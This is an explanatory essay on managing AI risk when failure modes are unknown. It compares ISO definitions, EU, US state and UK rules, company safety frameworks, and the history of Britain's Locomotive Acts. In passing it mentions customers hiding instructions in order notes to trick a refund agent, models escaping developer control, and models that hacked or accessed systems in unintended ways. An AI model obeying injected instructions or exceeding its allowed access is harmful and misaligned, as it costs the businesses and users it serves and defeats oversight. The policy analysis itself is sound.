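# Managing AI risk and establishing AI safety when failure modes are unknown

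## Risk, safety and deep uncertainty

AI risk management is the practice of working out how an AI system could cause harm, estimating how likely and severe that harm would be, and reducing the risk until it is acceptable. Engineers have long worked this way in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, and governments and AI companies have borrowed much of the method. People hope it will make AI systems safe. But a system can fail in ways that nobody assessing it thought of, so a developer can follow every rule, reduce every risk the rules list, and still not know whether the system is safe.

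### Harm, risk and safety

The standard definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Guide 51 is written for drafters of other standards and covers how to write about safety. ISO/IEC confirmed it in July 2025, so its wording is current. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

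Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of customer service. An agent is a model that can act as well as write, and this one can look up orders and issue refunds. Its power to send money is a hazard. (Guide 51 is mostly about physical products, so counting lost money as damage to property stretches the definition a little.) A failure mode is a particular way in which a system, its users or its safeguards can go wrong. For example, the agent might refund the same order twice, or a customer might talk it into refunding a parcel that arrived. One hazard can have many failure modes, and the shop's staff will write down only some of them. The rest are unlisted failure modes, even if people outside the shop know about them, as customers trading tips on a forum may.

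An ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable, or "acceptable", risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so a safe product can still hurt somebody. The guide advises against using "safety" as a label because buyers may take it as a promise that no risk remains. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

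That definition makes no exception for risks that nobody has noticed, but a few paragraphs later ISO/IEC explain "safe" much more narrowly, as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". The difference hardly matters for a helmet or a kettle, since decades of use have revealed most of the hazards, but it may matter more than anything else for a new AI system. The broader reading is better for judging AI rules because an injury is just as severe when its cause was unrecognised. On that reading, safety is the absence of unacceptable total risk, where total risk is the residual risk from listed and unlisted failure modes together.

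AI policies sometimes mix this definition of risk with the one in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard numbered ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation applying the standard. If the refund agent wrongly rejects one valid claim in fifty, customers are harmed because they lose money, but a shop whose main objective is to cut refund costs could count the same behaviour as an opportunity. ISO 31000 works as intended for any organisation and any kind of risk, but a company that reports its risks as "managed" in this sense may have protected only its own objectives. The wording may change, as a committee is revising a draft of the third edition.

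### The five stages of risk management

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They take this structure from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for the content, because Guide 51 concerns harm. The refund agent illustrates each stage, and all the figures for the shop are invented.

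Planning establishes what the agent is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable. The shop decides that wrong payments may occur in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations and that no single conversation may cost more than £200. These criteria determine which harms are assessed later. If the shop sets a limit for wrong payments but none for wrong refusals, the later stages will not account for customers whose valid claims the agent rejects.

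In the identification step, the staff list what could go wrong. Under ISO/IEC's procedure, they consider both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use the supplier did not intend but could readily predict from how people behave. This clearly includes a customer who lies about a missing parcel and, by now, one who hides instructions to the agent in an order note. The staff also list double refunds and payments to the wrong account. No one anticipates that a customer might type "please cancel everything", meaning one order, and that the agent might refund every purchase the customer has ever made.

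In the analysis stage, the staff estimate how often each listed failure happens and what it costs. Records of 100,000 past conversations contain 100 double refunds, averaging £60, so a double refund has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per conversation and an expected cost of £6,000 per 100,000 conversations. The shop has no such records for hidden instructions. Staff can test the agent with their own attacks, but a few employees' success rate over an afternoon is weak evidence of how well determined fraudsters will do.

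During evaluation, the shop compares these estimates with the criteria. Double refunds alone use up the whole allowance for wrong payments, so the shop has to reduce them.

ISO/IEC's order of priority for mitigating risk is design changes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. Here, the design change makes the payment system reject a second refund on the same order, whatever the agent requests. A guard would be a human employee who approves refunds above £100. Information would be a warning to customers that the shop prosecutes fraud, which probably achieves the least. After the design change, double refunds fall to 1 in 10,000, and the remaining ones come from purchases split across two order numbers. The staff then check again whether the residual risk is tolerable.

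Ziosi and colleagues deliberately use "mitigation" where ISO 31000 uses "treatment", because treatment includes transferring or accepting a risk. For example, a shop that insures itself against refund fraud has treated the risk without making wrong payments less likely.

The staff in this example followed the whole procedure, but none of its five stages caught the "cancel everything" failure. ISO/IEC's loop runs once for each identified hazard, so nobody estimates the risk of an unlisted failure, compares it with the criteria or designs a safeguard for it. Most risk management standards also call for monitoring once a product is in use. The first customer to receive six years of refunds will probably show up in the shop's accounts, and staff can then add the failure mode to the list. How much monitoring helps depends on how much harm the first occurrence does.

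A shop that uses an AI agent can state the agent's purpose in one sentence, but the developer of a frontier AI system, a general-purpose model that can perform a wide range of tasks, cannot. A system with more uses has more ways to fail that nobody has listed. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems and predate frontier AI.

### Kinds of ignorance

People who assess a system can be ignorant of different things. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) began with a kind of ignorance that businesses handle easily. If the owner knows every possible outcome and its probability, the losses over many ventures become a fixed cost, like rent, even though no single venture is predictable. The shop can treat double refunds this way once it has its 100,000 records.

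Knight reserved the word "risk" for such measurable cases and used "uncertainty" for cases where the outcomes may be clear enough but no one can measure their probabilities. (Guide 51 doesn't restrict "risk" in this way, and the word keeps its ordinary meaning in what follows.) Knight explained that measuring a probability requires a group of similar instances to count, and some situations are too nearly unique to belong to one. Fraud through hidden instructions is a case of uncertainty in this sense. The shop knows what the fraud would look like, but the supplier replaces the agent's underlying model every few months and fraudsters change their methods too, so last year's rate may have little bearing on this year's. Knight also conceded, though later readers often omit this, that someone facing a single decision will form an opinion of the odds anyway and act on it just as they would on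 a measured probability. People produce numbers in both cases, and his distinction concerns how much evidence supports them.

People may also not know which outcomes are possible. Knight mentioned this kind of ignorance only in passing, as occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. It is nearly central to *Radical Uncertainty*, in which the economists Kay and King (2020) write: "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen." Their term covers more than unimagined outcomes. They use it for any uncertainty that a person cannot remove by looking something up or represent with a known probability distribution, including vagueness, ambiguity and badly defined problems. They say they are mainly interested in the wide range of cases between unlikely events whose probability can be calculated and events that nobody can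 imagine.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider that corner decisive for frontier AI. They contrast it with drug regulation. A new medicine may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to test for it and what it costs, and the open question is how often this drug causes it at a given dose. With frontier AI, they argue, analysts cannot complete the list of events that need probabilities. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have been imagined but have not happened, and those that no one has imagined. They also warn of what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones, which limits analysts to the first group.

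An analyst can always complete a list of failure modes by adding a line for "anything else" and giving it a probability. This is logically valid, and it is better than omitting the line, which amounts to assigning it a probability of zero. But no one has counted instances of "anything else", so the analyst has to estimate its probability by judging how much the list is likely to have missed.

When a group of assessors leaves a failure mode off its list, someone else may already have thought of it. Some unlisted failures are therefore easy to find, because a customer, a rival or a researcher in another field could name them if asked.

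### Deep uncertainty

Researchers who advise governments on long-range planning use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which several of these kinds of ignorance occur together. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, defines it as a state in which decision-makers do not know, or do not agree on, how probable the different futures are or what effects their actions would have. His example is the next fifty years of energy and transport. Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016), in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, extend the definition to disagreement about what the system is, where its boundaries lie and which outcomes matter. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American research organisation where Lempert works, similarly includes uncertainty about the right model of the system, the probabilities and how to value the results.

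For AI, the most important part of these definitions is that experts cannot agree on which outcomes are possible, how they would arise or how probable they are. Disagreement about values is just as real, but in risk management it comes up at the planning stage, when someone has to decide what is tolerable. The refund agent raises little deep uncertainty, because ten competent people would list many of the same failures and argue mostly about how often each would happen. The same people may disagree about whether the worst outcomes are possible for a model that can do months of research on its own.

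### Three claims and a sum

A developer who has complied with a rule may be making any of three claims. A process claim is that the developer followed a required procedure, for example that the shop carried out its risk assessment, tested the agent and had a manager sign the form. A listed-risk claim is that the risks on a list are down to a stated level, for example that double refunds now occur in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. A total-risk claim is that the total risk is acceptable, which is what "safe" means. Documents can establish the process claim, and measurement can often establish the listed-risk claim. The total-risk claim also requires a reason to think that failures missing from the list add little to the total risk. Developers who try to give such a reason usually do so in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for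 a stated use.

The gap between the last two claims is a matter of addition:

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk

The listed and unlisted risks must be in the same unit, such as wrong payments per conversation. Adding their probabilities slightly overcounts, because a listed and an unlisted failure can occur in the same conversation, but if the two are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, that happens once in a million conversations. If a rule cuts the listed risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, wrong payments from listed failures fall from 100 to 10 per 100,000 conversations, but the total still depends on the unlisted risk, which the rule did not require anyone to estimate.

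| Unlisted risk (wrong payments per 100,000 conversations) | Total before the rule | Total after the rule | Reduction in total risk | Within the shop's limit of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 11 | 89% | Yes |
| 100 | 200 | 110 | 45% | No |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,010 | 8% | No |

The developer's evidence of compliance is the same in all three rows. Eliminating the listed risk would bring the middle row exactly to the limit and barely change the bottom one.

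A shop can eventually find out which row it is in by counting its wrong payments, which are frequent, small and visible in the accounts. It can do this without a complete list of causes. People most want assurance about frontier AI for harms that are rare and very large, and these can't be counted the same way because nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to estimate a rate.

The rule still prevents 90 wrong payments per 100,000 conversations in every row, so the shop can know that it is worth its cost without knowing the unlisted risk, provided the rule does not increase that risk. ISO/IEC warn drafters about measures that reduce one risk and create another, as would happen if the shop stored copies of customers' passports to fight fraud and then lost them. Other safeguards reduce the unlisted risk. If the payment system refuses to send more than £200 in any one conversation, the customer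 who typed "please cancel everything" gets £200 at most, even though nobody at the shop had thought of that failure when they set the cap.

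## What current AI rules ask developers to show

A rule's demands determine whether compliance supports a process claim, a listed-risk claim or a total-risk claim. For example, a law might require each shop with a refund agent to publish a policy on wrong payments and follow it. Compliance would support only a process claim, because a shop whose policy tolerated one wrong payment in every ten conversations would comply as fully as a shop that tolerated one in a million. To support a total-risk claim, the law would have to limit wrong payments from every cause, including causes nobody has thought of, and require an accountant to count the wrong payments.

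Real AI rules are longer and tend to mix different kinds of demands. A reader can sort them out by checking what the developer has to show and to whom, who decides how much risk is acceptable, and how the rules treat dangers that nobody foresaw. The verbs also matter, because if a rule only requires a developer to "describe" its approach to a risk, compliance proves only that the developer described it.

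### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its most detailed risk management duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Providers are roughly the companies that develop AI for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, or build it into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for the products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

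The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, sets out a cycle like the one in ISO/IEC's guide. A provider must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The remedies follow the guide's order of priority and add training for the organisations that use the system. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

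"Reasonably foreseeable" covers more than the risks the provider actually foresaw. If customers are already sharing a trick on a public forum, a provider has little excuse for leaving it off its list, because a reasonable provider would have looked. The phrase therefore covers many unlisted failure modes that somebody else could name, but not failures that no competent person would have predicted. The article also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it excludes dangers with no technical remedy, however well known.

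The most ambitious requirement is in paragraph 5, which says the provider's measures must bring the residual risk of each hazard, and the "overall residual risk" of the system, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". In context, the overall residual risk is better read as what remains of the risks the provider has identified as known or foreseeable, since those are the risks the measures address. A broader reading would make this a claim about total risk, including the risk from failures nobody listed. Even on that reading, Article 9 gives no method for estimating the unlisted part and no figure for what is acceptable.

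Paragraph 5 also doesn't specify who makes the judgment. In practice it is usually the provider, because most providers of high-risk systems assess conformity themselves and keep documentation ready for the authorities. Some systems need approval from an outside body.

Providers evaluate dangers nobody foresaw after the system is on the market, when they must use data collected from the system in use to evaluate "other risks possibly arising". Suppose a hiring tool turns out to mark down applicants who once took a year off to care for a parent. Some applicants miss out on jobs before the provider notices the pattern and adds it to the list of risks, but the harm to each person is limited and the provider can correct the tool. Discovering risks after release is much less reassuring for a model whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people.

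### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones, which the act calls models with "systemic risk". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

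Signatories must also compile a list of other risks the model might pose, using reports of incidents and near misses and what they know about similar models. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for an ability already named. Of the rules in this section, this one comes closest to requiring a search for unlisted failure modes. However, a signatory that searches in good faith and finds nothing has met its obligation, and how much that result proves depends on how good the search was.

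The Code is also more specific than Article 9 about how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the signatory defines tiers by measurable model capabilities and must explain how it uses those tiers to decide what is acceptable. It adds a safety margin to account for uncertainty in its assessment. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall systemic risk acceptable. It must report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

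The developer sets the acceptable level of risk, and a regulator reads the argument for it. The Code doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. If the AI Office demanded good evidence about the overall risk, compliance could support something close to a total-risk claim for large-scale harms. Even that claim would be partly limited to harms that can be foreseen, because the act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. If the AI Office accepted a summary of four assessments, compliance would support a listed-risk claim at best.

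### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a training-compute cut-off. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws, these developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". Most people call this a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds (the levels of model ability at which it requires stronger safeguards), its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.

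The public sees the framework and, at each major release, a summary of the developer's risk assessments. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary of the risks from models the developer uses internally, normally every three months.

SB 53 puts no ceiling on capability thresholds and no limit on the risk that may remain. A developer could comply by publishing and following thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which gives any measurable limit in the framework some legal force. Compliance supports a listed-risk claim if the framework has such limits and a process claim if it doesn't. The legislators wrote that they intended to create transparency and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

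The law's central definition leaves out unforeseen dangers, because it limits "catastrophic risk" to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A model that gradually persuaded thousands of people to stop taking their medicine would probably meet neither condition, though a signatory to the EU Code would have to consider this risk as harmful manipulation.

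Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and one ground for reporting is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is "foreseeable" by definition. A disaster that nobody could have foreseen might therefore not count on that ground, though the attorney general would no doubt argue that the developer should have foreseen it. Loss of control and tampering with model weights are separate grounds, and they apply whenever someone dies or is injured, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

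SB 53 gives people outside the assessment team some ways to inform the state. Members of the public can report incidents, and developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report to the authorities a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, so a company may learn from another's incident about a risk it had not listed.

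New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer accused of breaking that rule would have had to argue about the risk itself, regardless of its documentation. The governor's amendments removed the prohibition and aligned the act with California's law.

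### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The three laws are very similar in scope and substance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national compliance standard because developers will offer their models in all three states. If so, developers across the country will follow California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the word "foreseeable."

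Illinois adds an audit requirement that California and New York lack, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text that passed its first chamber) requires an auditor with access to technical experts in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents, and the developer can't tie the fee to the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

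The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. This outside check makes a process claim far more credible. Because the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor can check whether the company applied the thresholds and safeguards it promised. The auditor doesn't have to say whether the thresholds are low enough or whether the framework has missed a danger, so a company that follows a poor framework exactly should pass.

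The public may read too much into the phrase "independently audited AI". With financial audits, investors know that a clean result means the accounts fairly present the company's finances, and that it is not a promise that the business will survive.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page accord. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Internal controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work. A committee of independent board members receives the reports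 and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Auditing whether a control works is more useful than auditing whether the company followed its policy, because a company could run its monitoring software exactly as its policy requires and still miss half the attacks. With measurable standards, audits of whether controls work could support a listed-risk claim. But the companies write the standards themselves, and the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu summarized its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

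The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the commitments for each company listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is supposed to check, and the commitments set no date for the auditors to finish.

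Lists like the one in the accord grow in response to incidents. For example, the companies are to make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that this language followed disclosures by three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, about models that had done so. In his account, the accord contains no general duty to look for unknown failure modes.

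| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | Who sets the acceptable level | A danger nobody foresaw | Claim that compliance supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Known and foreseeable risks reduced; overall residual risk acceptable | Mostly itself; authorities on request; sometimes an outside body | Usually the provider | Joins the list after monitoring detects it | Listed-risk |
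| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks and any others it finds are acceptable, singly and overall | AI Office | Developer, with reasons the AI Office can challenge | Developer must search for it | Listed-risk; closest to total-risk |
| California SB 53 | A published framework, and obedience to it | Public; state emergency office | Developer | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk | Process; listed-risk where the framework has measurable limits |
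| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Public; state | Developer | Much the same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Auditor; public; state | Developer | Much the same as California | Same as California, with an independent check |
| White House accord | Working internal controls | Auditor; board committee | Developer | No stated duty to search | Process; listed-risk if the standards are measurable |

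### What the safety frameworks contain

Much of this depends on documents that the companies write. If a state can fine a developer only for breaking its own framework, a weak framework leaves the state little to enforce. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on any criterion it never mentions, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

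Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is one the researchers call aspirational, and companies in a young industry were unlikely to match the documentation of nuclear power stations. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already do. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which undercuts the defence that stronger commitments are impractical.

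Copying the best available practice wouldn't help much with unlisted failure modes, however, because all twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to find new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, suggested that red-teaming (testing in which people deliberately attack a system) might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None of them described a procedure for finding a category of danger that wasn't already on its list.

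Most of the companies monitor only two to four kinds of risk, and few explain why they left others out. Cohere explained that it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it considered the research on their likelihood immature. This is a defensible way to allocate a research budget, but a poor basis for a claim about total risk, because immature research means nobody knows how large the risk is.

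No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Because they state no limit, it is hard to claim that even the listed risks are low enough. Vagueness may also be rational, because a vague promise hardly exposes a company to the fines it could face under SB 53 for breaking a precise one, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

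The researchers acknowledge limits to their scores. The scores are based on written frameworks, and a company may do more than it has written down or less than it has promised. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it, because the practice doesn't appear in the framework they scored. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could score well for defining thresholds that are far too high. Scoring also takes judgement. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind here, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

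The two highest scores in the study belong to documents that have since been replaced. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and released version 3 of the policy in February 2026. OpenAI has since rewritten its Preparedness Framework as well. The overall scores are therefore best read as describing 2025, and someone judging a particular developer should check its current text. The near-zero results on finding new risks are harder to attribute to timing, since they were the same at all twelve companies.

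### The gaps a UK committee found

Britain has an AI Security Institute with a strong reputation for testing frontier models, but no law on frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by a cross-party group of members of Parliament, identifies ten gaps that result. (A guardrail here is a rule or technical limit meant to keep a system or its developer within bounds.)

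Four of the gaps concern what the government can find out. It has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and too little protection for whistleblowers. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, so it can't count on seeing a model before release. Three more gaps concern control. The government can't restrict or halt a deployment, and safeguards are too weak for what companies do with models before release and for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The committee also considers liability and redress inadequate.

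The remaining two directly affect whether anyone could call a model safe. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release. The committee says decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This differs from every rule in the table, where the developer usually sets the level. It is closer to ISO/IEC's definition of tolerable risk, which refers to society's values rather than the manufacturer's.

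The committee doesn't expect any single law to be enough, and it recommends several measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. If Parliament set a level of acceptable risk, developers would know what they had to show, but they would still need evidence that a model's total risk was below that level. None of the rules in the table specifies what that evidence would be for failures nobody has listed.

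## Checking whether a rule addresses the technology's real dangers

A developer can fully obey a clear rule and leave people no safer if the rule addresses the wrong danger. Suppose the shop's managers know a lot about theft and very little about AI agents. They might require a signature for every delivery and truthfully report that parcel theft had almost stopped, while the refund agent kept giving refunds to customers who hid instructions in order notes.

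### Howell's argument

In a short April 2024 post, *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, Bronwyn Howell argues that AI regulators are prone to this mistake. Howell teaches at Victoria University of Wellington and is a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Washington think tank that published the post.

She starts from the precautionary principle, the idea that people should introduce a technology with unknown effects cautiously and with some guardrails. Her difficulty with it is that people base precautions on what they already believe about a technology. She argues that decision-makers facing something opaque and complex tend to substitute a problem they already have a remedy for. She thinks they have little choice, because a regulator who insisted on managing every uncertainty would never permit the technology.

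Her example is the early motor car. In the late nineteenth century, she writes, regulations in Europe and the United States required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each car, which limited it to walking pace. Regulators knew that horses and carriages sometimes ran away, especially at speed, so they slowed cars down and warned bystanders. But a trained driver had far more control over a car than a coachman had over his horses. The rule therefore delayed the car's main benefit, its speed, to protect people from a danger posed mostly by horses.

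She argues that the rule also gave the public a false sense of security. People relying on the flag had no need to learn how to behave around fast traffic, a skill they needed as soon as governments relaxed the rules. Meanwhile, carbon emissions, which now look like the gravest danger, went unnoticed.

Howell suspects that AI regulators are doing the same thing when they borrow risk management from older technologies, since its tools assume known consequences and measurable risks. In the April post she mostly raises this as a question and doesn't name an AI rule that has misfired. Six months later, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) gave a technical reason. Risk management developed alongside software that engineers specify precisely, and she accepts that it probably works for "symbolic" AI, which follows rules people have written. But generative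 models adapt continually and produce endlessly varied output, and people use them inside social systems that nobody fully understands either. She concludes that risk management can't prevent harms no one could have foreseen, and she prefers rules for specific uses, with insurance to deal with the consequences of harm.

Howell's conclusion holds for safeguards designed against specific outcomes, because nobody can design one against an outcome nobody has thought of. But some safeguards, such as the shop's £200 cap, don't target a specific outcome. The cap works because the refund agent can move money in only a few ways, however varied its sentences are. Howell's argument is strongest where a model's possible actions are as varied as its words.

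### What the Locomotive Acts required

Parliament passed the British red flag rule in the Locomotives Act 1865, about twenty years before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. Legislators were thinking of traction engines, the steam-powered machines that contractors drove between farms to plough fields and haul loads. The act allowed these engines to weigh up to 14 tons and measure up to nine feet across, which was wider than some lanes. Their makers did not hide the chimney or muffle the steam, as builders of steam carriages had done in the 1830s.

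An 1861 act let road locomotives travel at 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns. The 1865 act cut the limits to 4 mph and 2 mph and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people riding or driving horses, signal the driver to stop when necessary, and help the horses past. The same section banned the crew from sounding the whistle on the road, or from opening the cylinder taps (which let out steam) within sight of a horse. Parliament presumably banned the whistle because its noise could frighten a horse and cause the accident it was meant to prevent, whereas a flag warned the rider without alarming the horse.

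The danger here is different from the one Howell describes. Parliament was concerned with what happened when real horses met a smoking engine on a narrow road, rather than treating the engine itself as a runaway horse. A horse that bolts with a cart behind it can kill people however well the engine driver steers. People also feared fatal collisions, blocked lanes and noise at night. All of these things happened, and the public gradually got used to the engines anyway.

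In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag in England. Someone still had to walk ahead, but at 20 yards, and only had to help horses past when they needed it. This was still several years before the petrol car, so by the time motorists appeared on English roads, national law no longer made them send out a flag, though some counties had tried to keep it through by-laws. The walking attendant and the 4 mph limit did apply to them. The reason lies in a phrase from 1865 that Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reproduces: the rules covered locomotives propelled by "Steam or any other than Animal Power". Those words caught a small petrol car as surely as a 14-ton engine. (Vermont passed a similar law in 1894, but it covered vehicles propelled by steam, and the state repealed it two years later.)

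Parliament solved the problem in 1896 by changing the definition. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* (vLex) exempted "light locomotives" from the older restrictions if they weighed under three tons unladen, drew at most one other vehicle and emitted no smoke or visible vapour except by accident. They could travel at up to 14 mph, unless regulations set a lower limit. They had to carry a bell or other device to give "audible and sufficient warning", and a lamp at night. Parliament had banned the use of the whistle in 1865 for the sake of horses.

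Heavy engines kept their old speed limits. In 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives Article IL*, a guide for employers, still gave limits of 4 mph on the highway and 2 mph in towns. Parliament evidently didn't think the 1865 limits had been a mistake for the machines they were meant to cover.

Light cars brought their own dangers. On 17 August 1896, three days after the new act received royal assent and before it came into force, a car giving demonstration rides in the grounds of the Crystal Palace in London struck and killed Bridget Driscoll. She is usually counted as the first pedestrian in Britain killed by a petrol car. In 1926, the first year of national records, nearly 4,900 people died on British roads.

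### What survives of the argument

This history is a poor example of substitution. The legislators of 1865 had seen the machines they were regulating, and the accidents they feared involved those machines. Howell may still be right that people turn to familiar remedies when they are uncertain, but she needs a better example of a legislature doing so.

Her point about delay still holds, but to a lesser extent. About ten years passed between Benz's first car and the act of 1896, and Britain had few cars for most of that time. The harm came from applying a definition written for older technology to cars. The drafters in 1865 couldn't have been expected to exempt a vehicle that didn't exist, but Parliament could have changed the wording sooner.

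Howell offers no evidence that the flag gave people a false sense of security. She would need some sign that people who had lived with the flag behaved more carelessly around fast cars than people who hadn't. The road deaths of the 1920s don't provide one, since few pedestrians by then had ever relied on a flag. But those deaths count against her suggestion that the public had more to fear from horses. Speed was one of the car's real dangers, and a 4 mph limit, whatever its other faults, would have prevented most of the deaths.

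Carbon emissions are her best case, and the acts support it better than she indicates. The 1861 act required engines to consume their own smoke, and the 1896 act excluded light vehicles that gave off visible vapour. Both rules targeted a nuisance people could see. Carbon dioxide is invisible, and burning fuel more completely gets rid of smoke by turning more of the carbon into carbon dioxide. An inspector could have certified every car in the country as smokeless without learning anything about the larger danger.

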